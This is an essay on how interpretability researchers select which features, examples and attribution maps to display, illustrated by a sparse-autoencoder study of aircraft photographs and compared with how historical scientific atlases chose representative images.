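# Choosing What to Show in Neural Network Interpretability: Feature Visualisations, Top-Activating Examples and Attribution Maps

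## What interpretability displays show and where selection enters

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. An image classifier or a language model computes a very large number of intermediate quantities that nobody can make sense of as raw numbers, so researchers turn some of them into displays, such as pictures, lists of text excerpts, or heat maps laid over a photograph. A display can hold only a small part of what the researchers might have shown. A rule, written or unwritten, selects that part, and what a reader may conclude from the display depends on that rule.

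### Units, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them using weights set during training, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. Each entry in the resulting list is a neuron. In image networks, a layer usually applies the same detector at every position in the picture, and a channel is the set of that detector's outputs across all positions. Here, *unit* means any single internal quantity that a display describes, whether a neuron, a channel or a feature (discussed below). The activation of a unit, written a(x), is its value on the input x.

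Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. This makes it hard to interpret a network by naming each neuron after what activates it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes as the hypothesis that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. It does this by giving each feature its own weighted mix of neurons and tolerating some overlap between the mixes. On this account, a feature is a direction in the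 space of activations that researchers treat as standing for one property of the input. Bereska and Gavves also require that a feature cannot be split into simpler independent factors, but in practice most researchers apply the word to whatever directions their method returns.

That method is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Let h be the vector of activations at some layer. The SAE's encoder computes a number f_i(h), never negative, for each of its features, and its decoder rebuilds h from those numbers:

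$$\hat h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + c_i)$$

The vector d_i is the direction of feature i, w_i and c_i are learned weights, b is a constant offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use, training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

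averaged over many inputs. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty that drives most of the f_i to zero on any given input, so that a few active features out of many account for each h. The factor ‖d_i‖ is there because training could otherwise lower the penalty for free, shrinking f_i and lengthening d_i in proportion. This looks like a technicality, but it affects how one may rank features, as the aircraft study below illustrates.

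Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 neurons, few enough for a patient reader to look at them all. In the run they studied most closely, they decomposed the layer into 4,096 features. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the largest has far more features than anyone will look through. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features on average were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word).

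### The three displays

A list of top-activating examples contains the k inputs x from a dataset D on which a unit's activation a(x) is highest. For text, x is usually a token plus the words around it, while for images it may be a whole picture or a patch.

A feature visualisation needs no dataset. It is a synthetic input, made by optimisation to drive the unit's activation up:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

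where R is a penalty on inputs of an unwanted kind and λ sets its strength. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this formula with a classifier's score for one class in place of a(x), and with the sum of squared pixel values as the penalty. They started from an image of zeros, computed by back-propagation how a change in each pixel would alter the score, adjusted the pixels accordingly and repeated, all with the network's weights held fixed. The procedure finds a local optimum, so there may be other images that would do as well. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, lists further targets: a neuron at one position, a whole channel, a whole layer. Without any penalty or other constraint the optimisation tends to produce noise that excites the unit strongly and resembles nothing, so the look of the picture owes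 a good deal to the constraint.

An attribution map concerns one input, and shows how much each part of it contributed to an output or an activation. The simplest kind uses the gradient. Near a given image I₀, Simonyan and colleagues approximate the score for class c by a linear function:

$$S_c(I) \approx w \cdot I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each pixel's brightness in the map is the size of its entry in w, taking the largest of the three colour values. A small change to a bright pixel would move the score a lot, but this doesn't necessarily mean the pixel contributed a lot to the score, and the many later methods define contribution in other ways. A top-activating list and a feature visualisation describe a unit across inputs, while an attribution map describes one prediction and may not hold for another photograph.

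### Six points of choice

To publish an interpretability display, researchers must choose the model and layer, the units, the pool of inputs, the rule for ranking those inputs, the display settings, and what to include in the paper.

Researchers often choose a layer because they expect to find interesting features there. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of their model because they expected its features to be abstract. They also chose the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, partly because it is smaller than the alternative and so takes less compute to work with. For SAE features, the training run is also part of the selection. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) starts from earlier findings that SAEs trained on the same activations from different random seeds can learn substantially different features. It finds that features which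 recur across seeds carry most of the signal, while those that do not recur respond mainly to rare surface forms. A striking feature found in only one run may therefore reflect that run more than the network.

Rules for picking units vary widely. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of vision SAEs, drops features that fire too rarely, ranks the rest by mean activation over all images and interprets the top 200. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes the 100 features that do the most damage when set to zero and compares them with 100 random active features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) draws features at random from the full SAE, though it too keeps only those that pass an activation threshold somewhere in the text. To reach a target of 250 usable features, it drew 300 from an SAE on Pythia-160M and 2,000 from one on Apertus-8B,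 both language models, so "a random sample of features" can mean different things.

The same study shows how much the choice of pool matters, since different bodies of text activate different features. Templeton and colleagues drew their text examples from public datasets that contain none of the dialogue data Anthropic used to fine-tune Claude, and they warn that features related to such dialogue may not show up clearly. They collected their image examples by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. A top-activating example is also only the strongest in its pool, and texts outside the pool may activate the feature more. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that writes texts meant to activate a given direction. For 31% of the 512 SAE features tested, the best of eight such texts produced a higher activation than anything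 in a corpus of 10 million tokens.

By default, researchers rank the examples in the pool by activation and show the highest. Some, including Templeton and colleagues, also collect examples with weaker activations. For attribution maps, the equivalent choice is which inputs to map. Simonyan and colleagues showed maps for randomly selected test images.

Display settings affect what a feature appears to respond to. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) shows up to 18 tokens on either side of the token with the strongest activation, removes duplicate excerpts, and marks every stretch of text where the activation reaches 60% of the excerpt's maximum. With a threshold of 30%, the same feature could appear to respond to longer phrases. The colour scale in a heat map has a similar effect.

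Publication is the last stage at which selection can enter. A curated display contains items that a person picked after looking at the candidates. An unfiltered display contains every candidate, or a sample fixed before anyone looked. A single work may contain both kinds. *Feature Visualization* has a figure of random directions that, according to its caption, were hand-picked for interpretability, and an appendix with all the channels of the network.

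### The choices in a study of aircraft photographs

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, describes each of these steps openly enough for a reader to follow. Sharma fine-tuned ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier, to sort aircraft photographs into 70 families, and it reached 92.2% accuracy on test images. The network's final stage represents each photograph as a 7 × 7 grid of positions, with a vector of 768 numbers at each position. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 features on these vectors, and its reconstructions explain 99.8% of the variance.

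| Choice | What Sharma did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Model and layer | One classifier, final feature stage, one SAE | 8,192 features |
| Pool of inputs | Patches of the test photographs, about 1,000 photographs with 49 patches each | About 49,000 patches |
| Ranking of inputs | By the feature's activation | Top 50 patches per feature, about 0.1% |
| Units, by formula | By mean activation over those 50 patches | 100 features, 1.2% |
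| Units, by eye | "Visually interpretable" and varied in subject | 8 features, 0.1% |
| Display settings | Patches saved with their source photographs | Both views available for inspection |
| Publication | A figure of top patches | 16 features, including the 8 |

The top 50 patches show what a feature's strongest activations look like, but not what the feature does on the other 48,950 or so patches. They may also be less varied than a reader would expect, because the procedure as Sharma describes it does not limit a photograph to one patch. A family has about 14 test photographs on average, and for three of the eight chosen features, all 50 patches come from a single family (the Boeing 737, the Dash 8 and the Boeing 747), so some photographs probably appear several times.

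Anyone can rerun a ranking of features by mean activation, but the top hundred will not be typical. The ranking favours features with at least fifty strong patches over features for rare structures, and it compares activations that may not share a scale. Sharma's penalty, as the paper gives it, lacks the factor ‖d_i‖, so a feature could rank low merely because training gave it a small activation and a long direction. Ranking by mean activation over all images, as the vision study did, would have favoured different features, including ones that fire weakly but often. Because a formula chose the hundred, Sharma could have labelled all of them and reported how many made sense. The paper gives no such count, which would have been informative at least about the most active features.

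Eight features then remain, picked by eye. They include features for landing gear, the windows of business jets and the struts between a biplane's wings. Sharma acknowledges that they "may not be representative of the full SAE dictionary", but they are evidence that this SAE contains features with a recognisable dominant theme. None of the eight is confined to one aircraft part across its top patches, and the landing-gear features also fire near engines and on the lower fuselage. Sharma chose these features partly for their clarity, so I would not expect the others to be much cleaner, though variety was also a criterion.

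Sharma also tested each of the eight features on its own top 50 patches. Blurring the selected patch and its neighbours, a 3 × 3 block, lowered the classifier's raw score for the correct family by 4.5 on average, against 1.1 for a random block in the same photograph. It changed the predicted family in 22% of cases, against 4.5% for the random block. The selected regions therefore matter to the classifier, but it is harder to say whether they matter because a clear-looking feature pointed to them, since a random block may well show sky and Sharma did not repeat the test with features chosen at random.

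Setting the feature itself to zero across the whole photograph lowered the score by only 0.098 and changed no predictions. Sharma's explanation, that the classifier spreads its evidence over many features, seems plausible. A reader who saw only the patches labelled "landing gear" could easily have supposed that the classifier relies on that feature to recognise the aircraft, since nothing in the patches would indicate otherwise.

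The display settings matter in this study too. Blurring the single displayed patch reduced the feature's activation by 0.31, while blurring the 3 × 3 block reduced it by 1.58, so much of what activates the feature lies outside the patch in the figure. The paper's table of statistics can also mislead, though less seriously. For one feature it lists a mean of 0.718 and a maximum of 0.657, which would be impossible for raw activations, because Sharma rescaled each column separately.

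### Existence, prevalence and full description

The aircraft study supports some kinds of claim much better than others. An existence claim states that some unit of a certain kind exists, and one sound case is enough to establish it, even if the researcher searched for that case. Templeton and colleagues present their first four features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, to support this kind of claim, and leave claims about most features until later. Bricken and colleagues also call their detailed cases an existence proof and say that they cherry-picked them to be easy to analyse.

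A prevalence claim states what share of units are of a given kind. Curated examples are weak evidence for one, because eight interpretable features out of 8,192 are compatible with any share from 0.1% to 100%. A random sample of 100 features estimates the share to within about ten percentage points. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. About 65% of the features in their largest SAE were "dead" (they never activated over 10 million tokens), so a share of all features will differ greatly from a share of the live ones.

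Published wording often leaves unclear whether a claim applies to a few features or to most of them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines the statement that "sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features". The statement is true if a few such features exist, but many readers will take it to mean that most of the features are interpretable.

A full description of one unit requires its specificity, the share of the unit's activations that fit its label, and its sensitivity, the share of inputs fitting the label on which the unit activates. A random sample of units does not provide such a description. Bricken and colleagues examined both properties for a feature they label "Arabic script". Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The figure is 98% for strong activations and 25% for the weakest, so a list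 of top examples would have made the feature look more specific than it is. Its sensitivity was worse. In a random sample of text, the feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different feature activated on them instead.

A label can do well on one measure and fail on the other. The usual automated check, the autointerpretability score, uses a language model to judge how well a machine-written label predicts a unit's activations. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight features that score above 0.9 on this check but have zero sensitivity on newly generated text, although the generated passages may be at fault for three of them. On specificity, the post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates, by eye from a published graph, that the Golden Gate Bridge label fits fewer than 10% of that feature's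 activations.

### Three views of how to select

Researchers disagree about which selection rule to follow. Some favour choosing the clearest cases because some structure is too intricate to be an accident even when cherry-picked, as Olah and Jermyn argue in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. Others favour showing everything, or a sample fixed before anyone looked, so that readers can judge how typical the good cases are. A third view is that the origin of a display matters less than whether readers can use it correctly. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) tests how well a language model can use different displays of a feature by asking it which of two new images activates that feature more.

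## How makers of scientific atlases chose their images

From the eighteenth century on, anatomists, botanists and eventually particle physicists published atlases in which one plate often had to stand for a whole class of things, and they disagreed about how to choose which skeleton, flower or particle track to print. The historians of science Daston and Galison (1992) traced these choices through atlases from many fields in *The Image of Objectivity*. *Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 2007), the book that grew out of that essay, distinguishes three ideals. Under truth to nature, an atlas maker drew the type underlying the specimens. Under mechanical objectivity, the atlas maker reproduced a specimen, including its peculiarities, with as little intervention as possible. Under trained judgement, an expert brought out the pattern that mattered.

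### What an atlas is for

The word "atlas" comes from maps. Gerard Mercator used it for his map of the world in 1596, and it seems to have spread to illustrated scientific works in the mid-nineteenth century, when publishers printed the plates separately in a very large format. Daston and Galison also apply it to earlier books of the same kind.

No two livers are alike, and anatomists couldn't generalise about livers if they treated each one as a new case. Scientists work instead with what Daston and Galison call "working objects", manageable and shared representatives of the part of nature under study. A working object can be an atlas plate, a standard laboratory process or a type specimen, the individual that stands for a species. It is an intermediate step between raw nature and concepts or theories. Scientists form their concepts from it and apply them to it, so a bad choice of working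 object can mislead everyone who comes later.

Readers also use atlases to train their eyes. A student learns from the plates to tell a typical liver from one with hepatitis. When a new kind of image appeared, such as the X-ray pictures of the early twentieth century, the whole field had to learn how to read it. Most readers may never see a rare specimen except in a plate. Jean Cruveilhier, a French pathologist whose atlas of diseased organs appeared between 1829 and 1835, pointed out that an anatomist can look at a normal organ twenty times, while a pathologist who misses a case may never meet another. His readers had few chances to check his choices against cases of their own.

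### Truth to nature

Bernhard Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, published his plates of the human skeleton and muscles in 1747. He cleaned and reassembled a skeleton, propped it up, and checked the positions of the hip bones, thorax and collarbones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. To help his artist, Jan Wandelaar, get the proportions right, Albinus put up two grids, one 4 Rhenish feet from the skeleton and the other 40. Wandelaar stood where the two grids lined up and copied the skeleton square by square onto a plate with matching lines.

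The engravings show a corrected version of that skeleton. Albinus had picked it because it was male, of middle height, well proportioned and free of deformity, and where it still fell short, he wrote, the less perfect parts "were mended in the figure". He compared this to a painter leaving a blemish out of a handsome face. He saw no conflict between measuring and mending because, as Daston and Galison explain, he thought the perfect skeleton as real as any particular one. He thought a picture could show it even if no body contained it, but only someone who had studied real skeletons minutely could draw it. Albinus, who took it for granted that a perfect skeleton was a man's, worked without any check comparable to the grids that controlled the artist.

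Goethe, a poet who also wrote on anatomy and botany, departed further from individual specimens. His sketch of the *Urpflanze*, the archetypal plant, does not depict any actual species. He held that no particular animal could serve as the pattern for all animals, and that an archetype had to come from a long series of observations, since any single observation depends on the light, the weather and the observer's mood, among other things. He therefore saw abstraction as a precaution against the quirks of individual observers, though many scientists two generations later thought it introduced those quirks into the images.

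Other atlas makers of the time preferred to draw individuals. William Hunter based his *Anatomy of the Human Gravid Uterus* (1774) on thirteen bodies at different stages of pregnancy and defended what he called the "simple portrait", which shows an object as the artist saw it. He acknowledged that a picture of one subject will often be indistinct or defective in places, while a figure made up from several studies can show in one view what no single body displays. He still expected his thirteen women to stand for pregnant women in general. Daston and Galison call such images "characteristic" because they locate the type in an individual. Although Hunter did not correct defects in the pictures, he chose and prepared the bodies. He injected one womb with spirits to restore roughly the shape he guessed it had when the abdomen was first opened. The historian Ludmilla Jordanova has also shown that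 his figures follow the artistic conventions of the day.

Measurement and taxonomy supplied further rules. Gottlieb Gluge, an anatomist in Brussels, weighed organs to the hundredth of a gram for his 1853 atlas and used averages to set limits to normal variation. Botanists and zoologists let one individual, the type specimen, represent a species, and usually chose the first that anyone had found. Galison (2019), in *Epistemic Virtues*, a talk published with its discussion, calls this rule stranger than the others, since being found first has little to do with being typical. He adds that the choice isn't quite arbitrary. An explorer who believes a turtle belongs to a new species will not put forward one that looks almost like a known species, so type specimens tend to be distinctive.

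### Mechanical objectivity

Truth to nature depended on trusting the person who drew the type. Galison suggests that this trust failed in the nineteenth century because too many people were drawing types. As the number of scientists grew, each published his own idea of the underlying heart, skull or crystal, and the pictures contradicted one another. Illustrators also faced pressure from established theories. In 1869 Walter Fitch, a prolific plant illustrator, warned other botanical artists that orchids vary so much that anyone who drew an odd specimen correctly risked upsetting some authority's favourite theory.

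Atlas makers responded by transferring the object to the page by a fixed procedure, whether tracing, photography or drawing under strict rules. The camera became the emblem of this ideal, but drawings could meet it too. Galison (2014), in *Scientific Forms of Sight*, gives the example of Otto Funke, a Leipzig physiologist who drew the crystals he had made from blood and other body fluids. Funke knew that the yellow at the edge of his field of view came from the microscope's lens, and he drew it anyway. Goethe would have found this absurd, but Funke thought it his duty to pass on what he saw, including what he knew to be false.

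Mechanical objectivity could therefore make images less accurate, and its followers knew it. Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of tissue sections in 1927, advised colleagues to send their preparations straight to the publisher for mechanical reproduction. He thought drawings were better than photographs in many respects, but that photographs were much better as proof. He left the torn edges of his sections in the pictures to show the limits of the technique. Even so, he supervised the photographers and engravers throughout and had dust and crack lines removed, so he still had to judge which flaws belonged in the picture.

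Francis Galton hoped to picture the typical member of a group without relying on anyone's judgement. For the composite portraits he described in 1878, he had each member's face drawn on transparent paper and exposed a single photographic plate to all the drawings in turn. Features that many faces shared came out strongly and the rest blurred. He could also vary the exposure times, for instance to give closer relatives more weight in a family portrait. The plate recorded something like a weighted average, and Galton praised its mechanical precision over the fancies of artists. But he still had to choose the group and the weights. The method also produces a composite from any set of faces, even those of men who share only a conviction for murder, so his composite of murderers was not evidence that murderers have a typical face.

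The British physicist Arthur Worthington changed from one ideal to the other during his career. *Objektivität*, the German edition of Daston and Galison's book (2007), opens with his story. From 1875 Worthington studied what happens when a drop of mercury or milk hits a surface. He lit the splash with a powerful electric flash lasting about a millisecond and drew the after-image left on his retina. By varying the timing of the flash from drop to drop, he could catch successive stages. He made many drawings of each stage and chose from them to assemble a sequence, so what looks like the history of one splash combines drawings of many.

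The published sequences are symmetrical. In one from 1877, a drop of mercury that has fallen 76 millimetres onto a glass plate shoots out rays, which usually merge into 24 regularly placed arms. Worthington had also drawn many lopsided splashes, but he left them unpublished for almost twenty years, for sensible reasons. The drop tended to stick to the watch glass from which he released it, which made it wobble and land flattened or stretched. And because no irregularity ever recurred exactly, each one looked like an accident, with no bearing on splashes in general.

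In the spring of 1894 Worthington managed to photograph the splashes. The photographs agreed with his drawings in many details but were less regular than he had expected. In *The Splash of a Drop*, a lecture he gave at the Royal Institution that May, he looked for the cause in himself. He says, in a passage quoted in The Public Domain Review's *The Splash of a Drop (1895)*, that the observer's mind is filled with an ideal "Auto-Splash", whose perfection may never occur. On several occasions he had watched a splash with the naked eye while the camera recorded it, and had noted it down as quite regular, but the photograph showed that it was far from regular. He was looking at only one drop each time, so the error could not have come from picking the best drawings, and his expectations must have affected what he saw as well as what he published.

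Worthington concluded that he should discard the symmetrical figures. That was perhaps too harsh, since some of the irregularity did come from the watch glass, and a symmetrical drawing may show fairly well how an undisturbed drop would behave. But the published drawings were a poor guide to how often real drops behave that way, and his readers could not have found this out because he had withheld all the asymmetrical ones.

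### Normal variation and the reader's judgement

If an atlas shows a faithful X-ray of one individual and a patient's X-ray looks different, the difference may be a sign of disease or it may be harmless. Rudolf Grashey addressed this problem in his atlas of normal X-ray pictures, which went through six printings between 1905 and 1939. He avoided artistic retouching and marked the few places where he had added a contour by hand. He also warned that some parts of the body don't show up on the plate, that some marks on the plate match nothing an anatomist could find by dissection, and that turning the limb or the X-ray tube slightly makes outlines appear and disappear.

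Grashey gave the most prominence to striking, rare deviations that were still healthy, so that doctors would be less likely to mistake an unusual but harmless skull for a diseased one. He called these pictures *Steckbriefe*, "wanted posters". Albinus had selected cases near perfection, while Grashey selected cases near the limits of the normal. His rule was still demanding, because he had to know which oddities were harmless before he could print them.

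Daston and Galison see a larger change behind this. Albinus, Goethe and Hunter disagreed about what to draw, but all three thought that a single picture could stand for the whole range of variation. Grashey and his contemporaries thought a picture could show only that one particular configuration lay within the normal range, and that it took many pictures to give an idea of how far the range extended. Because these atlas makers declined to say what was typical, readers had to judge that for themselves from the cases shown.

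Gertrude Elles and Ethel Wood, who published a monograph on British graptolites (a group of fossils) in 1901, wanted mechanical reproductions with all their imperfections so that readers could check the written descriptions against them. They complained that earlier figures had been "more or less unconsciously idealised". But readers had to work harder to use such images. In his atlas of the spinal cord from the same year, Alexander Bruce left out the lines and labels that would have shown where the cells were, because he did not want to interfere with the plates. Daston and Galison note that no atlas maker could give up selection entirely, since a heap of unsorted specimens would have defeated the purpose of an atlas.

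Atlas makers who relied on readers' judgement had to train it. Frederic and Erna Gibbs made this an explicit aim of their 1941 atlas of electroencephalography, the recording of the brain's electrical activity. They hoped readers would learn to see at a glance what had taken others many hours to find. They recommended measuring wherever possible, but thought a "seeing eye", which comes from complete familiarity with the material, more valuable than any instrument. In his foreword to a 1952 atlas of cosmic-ray photographs, the physicist Patrick Blackett similarly advised physicists to learn to recognise every known type of event so that they could notice an unknown one. Galison remarks that physicists took the atlas form from medicine and reversed its use, treating a picture outside the normal range as a sign of discovery rather than disease.

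Some atlas makers used their expert judgement to shape the images themselves. Galison describes a 1960s skull atlas by two radiologists, Gerhart Schwartz and Charles Golthamer, who held that an exact reproduction could hide a tumour among everything around it. V. A. Firsoff, who mapped the Moon, distrusted single photographs because shadows change with the angle of the light, and argued for maps drawn by an artist who had studied a great many photographs. Robert Howard and his colleagues altered their images of the Sun's magnetic field to remove marks they attributed to the instrument. These practices resemble Albinus's mending, but he corrected his skeleton towards one that nobody had, while Schwartz and Golthamer wanted to show the tumour in a particular patient's head.

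Trained judgement also required less of the person judging. Finding Goethe's archetypes took someone of Goethe's ability, whereas the makers of the electroencephalography atlas, as Galison paraphrases them, said that anyone could learn to tell one kind of seizure from another in a course of several weeks. One can test that claim by giving the same recordings to several people who have taken the course and counting how often they agree and how often they are right. Galaxy Zoo works somewhat like this, in that members of the public go through training and take a test before they sort photographs of galaxies.

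Good results still would not explain how the trained reader decides. In the discussion of Galison's talk, W. Daniel Hillis doubted that people can explain their decisions any better than neural networks can, because people who have to give a reason often make one up. Galison agreed but thought that questioning a person can sometimes reveal more. Hillis also gave an example of experts selecting well. Zoologists classified animals by features such as jaw shape or the number of tailbones long before anyone could read DNA, and he said that sequencing had confirmed almost all of their judgements. This is generous, since sequencing has also led biologists to regroup many species, but the example shows that an expert's choice can be sound before anyone can check it independently.

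### Whether the three ideals are three stages

Historians and philosophers have discussed the scheme, including in a 2012 exchange in the journal *Metascience* between Daston and Galison and three others, Peter Dear, Ian Hacking and Matthew Jones. Some of Daston and Galison's own examples don't fit the scheme if it is read as a sequence of periods. Hunter insisted on drawing individuals in 1774, well before photography. In 1733, William Cheselden had his artists trace skeletons with a camera obscura, a device that projects an image onto a surface, yet he still chose every pose and corrected the plates by hand. Conversely, for a 1902 atlas of microscopic anatomy, Johannes Sobotta cut up photographs of two or three different preparations and joined them into one, partly to keep accidental features out, while assuring readers that his draughtsman had no room for subjective changes.

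The best-known overlap came in 1906, when Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal shared a Nobel Prize for their work on the nervous system. Golgi believed the brain was one continuous net, while Cajal believed it consisted of separate cells. In his Nobel lecture, Golgi presented images that he called simpler than nature and "semi-schematic". Cajal, as Galison tells it, could hardly stay in his seat, and Strevens, in *The Knowledge Machine*, quotes Cajal's charge that the pictures were "artificially distorted and falsified". Golgi had drawn what he believed was there, as he thought a good anatomist should, but he was wrong, and his way of drawing made the error harder for others to see.

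Daston and Galison have an answer to the complaint about periods. Their 1992 essay describes the chronology of the earlier atlases as a tendency and says that several of the categories coexisted. The preface to the German edition describes the history as one of rearrangement more than of breaks. In his chapter of *Objectivity in Science* (Padovani, Richardson and Tsou, 2015), Galison writes that mechanical objectivity "supplemented but did not eliminate" truth to nature, which in some ways continues to the present. This answer is convincing, but it gives up much of the scheme as a history of successive stages and leaves a set of options that have been open to anyone making an atlas since at least the nineteenth century.

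The boundary between mechanical objectivity and trained judgement has also shifted. The 1992 essay uses the electroencephalography atlas to show how mechanical objectivity eventually left judgement to the reader. Galison's 2019 talk uses what appears to be the same atlas as an example of trained judgement, an ideal that the essay does not name. Both descriptions fit, which suggests that trained judgement began as a way of coping with the judgement that mechanical objectivity required of readers.

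Another weakness is the choice of evidence. Daston and Galison say they did not attempt a comprehensive survey, and they chose each atlas for what it illustrates. Atlases chosen this way are enough to show that people deliberately followed each ideal, but not to show how common an ideal was, so they can't establish Daston and Galison's claim that typical images dominated anatomical atlases until the mid-nineteenth century.

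### Black holes and borderline cases

In the 2019 talk, Galison ties each ideal to a fear. Eighteenth-century naturalists feared losing sight of the plant among its moth-eaten specimens, and their successors feared a flood of contradictory ideals. Twentieth-century scientists worried that they could no longer tell a real effect from a fault in the apparatus or a harmless variation. A rule that guards against one of these dangers may do nothing about another or make it worse, as Funke's yellow edges show.

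The Event Horizon Telescope, a project to make images of black holes, collects data too sparse and noisy to determine a picture on their own. The researchers have to assume something about what the picture could look like, much as someone fitting a curve to scattered points has to decide first whether it should be a line or a circle. They will see nothing if they assume nothing, but if they assume too much they will see what they expected, which Galison calls the problem of the spring of Narcissus. The collaboration therefore divided its image-makers into teams that worked in complete secrecy from one another until they compared their pictures. It also varied the assumptions to see which parts of the picture survived. Secrecy keeps the teams from copying one another, but it can't protect them against an assumption they all share, and Galison asks how anyone would know that the assumptions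 had varied enough.

Galison does not extend this to displays of network units, but it closely parallels feature visualisation, where the look of the pictures also depends on the constraint. A comparable safeguard would be for separate groups to visualise the same unit under different constraints and compare the results. Like Grashey's readers, users of OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of images of network units, have to work out for themselves what is typical.

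In the discussion after the talk, Hillis proposed a way of choosing that was not on Galison's list. Atlas makers had mostly looked for the centre of a class, either a real specimen close to it or an imaginary one exactly on it. In computer science, Hillis said, neither works very well for describing a class, and it is better to use the members that only just belong. He had in mind the support vector machine, a method for separating two classes of points. Give each point x_i a label y_i, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. If a flat boundary can separate them, the method finds the one with the widest margin by solving

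$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i + b)\ \ge\ 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

where w and b fix the direction and position of the boundary. The solution depends only on points for which the left-hand side of the condition equals exactly 1, the ones at the edge of the margin. Delete every clear case far from the boundary and the answer stays the same.

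Hillis wasn't sure whether anyone had made an atlas in this way. Grashey came close with his wanted posters, which marked the limits of the normal with skulls and bones that were only just inside it. But the method needs labels. The psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out to Hillis that it works when somebody already knows which items belong to the class, whereas scientists are often still trying to find out what the class is. Seth Lloyd, another participant, added that there may be no distinct clusters to find. Grashey had some independent help with labelling, because whether a person is ill does not depend only on the X-ray. For a unit in a network, the borderline cases would be the inputs that barely activate it and those that just fail to. Lists of top-activating examples leave both out. To show them, a researcher would first need a way to decide, without looking at the activation, whether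 each input fits the label.

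## The case for choosing the clearest examples

Supporters of choosing the clearest examples argue that a young field learns most from a few striking cases, and that it matters little how many dull ones researchers passed over to find them. Olah and Jermyn defended this view in a March 2024 note, while still supporting a substantial role for quantitative work. They ask researchers to give observations of individual cases the same weight as measurements, and to keep checking the measurements against those cases.

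### Looking before measuring

In a mature field, researchers usually know which hypotheses they are choosing between. A physicist who wants to test general relativity against a named rival can look for a quantity on which the two theories disagree, and measuring it may be enough to decide between them. Interpretability researchers can't do this yet, because they still disagree about whether features are the right thing to look for. Olah and Jermyn compare them to a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain why the Sun shines. That physicist would not have considered nuclear physics, and could not have discovered it by using a statistic to compare the explanations already proposed.

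Summary statistics can also hide differences between datasets. The statistician Francis Anscombe made up four small sets of points with the same means, spread and correlation (about 0.82). On a graph, the first is a loose cloud around a straight line, the second a smooth curve, the third an exact line with one point out of place, and the fourth a vertical stack with a single point far to the right.

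In interpretability there is the further danger that a number doesn't track the property it stands for, however carefully researchers measure it. Olah and Jermyn take their example from their own laboratory, Anthropic. The usual SAE penalty pushes every active feature down equally hard, so features that ought to be strongly active come out too weak. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe an attempt to cure this with a different penalty on each activation x:

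$$P(x) = \frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bx), \qquad P'(x) = A\,\mathrm{sech}^2(Bx)$$

Its slope is A when x is near zero and falls to almost nothing as x grows, so it discourages weak activations but barely affects strong ones. The team measured how many features were active at a time and how much of the language model's performance survived when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. The new SAEs offered a better trade-off between the two, often by a wide margin, but the researchers found their features much harder to interpret. They traced this to a large number of features that fired very often, some on more than 10% of inputs, and no adjustment they tried fixed the problem.

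The penalty itself was still workable. A later training recipe in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the laboratory's series of online reports, uses a tanh penalty again, along with a rule that sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. The lack of a reliable way to measure quality is a more general problem. In *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning*, Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues acknowledge that they have no gold-standard way to judge an SAE and use the training loss as a proxy.

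The tanh episode is good evidence for looking at features, but it gives little support to looking only at the best ones, so cherry-picking needs a separate argument. The researchers presumably noticed the decline because they looked at ordinary features. Even a poor SAE probably contains a few clean features, and showing only those would have hidden the problem as well as the two numbers did.

### The signal of structure

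Olah and Jermyn use the term "signal of structure" for a pattern in the observations that cannot be an artefact of measurement or have come from another source, and so must reflect something in the object of study, even if nobody yet understands what. They describe it as an informal relative of statistical significance. In a significance test, the researcher states a hypothesis in advance and asks how often chance alone would produce the result, whereas here the researcher finds a pattern nobody predicted and judges it far too elaborate for chance.

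Their model case is Robert Hooke, whose *Micrographia* of the 1660s contained the first picture of cells. A lens can produce flare and distortion, but not rows of small walled chambers. Even if Hooke looked at hundreds of boring things without reporting them, the cells were real. They also cite two examples from neural networks. One is DeepDream, a program that alters a photograph to strengthen whatever a network already detects in it, until eyes and animals appear in the clouds. The other is the weights that connect curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier, which form patterns too regular to be noise.

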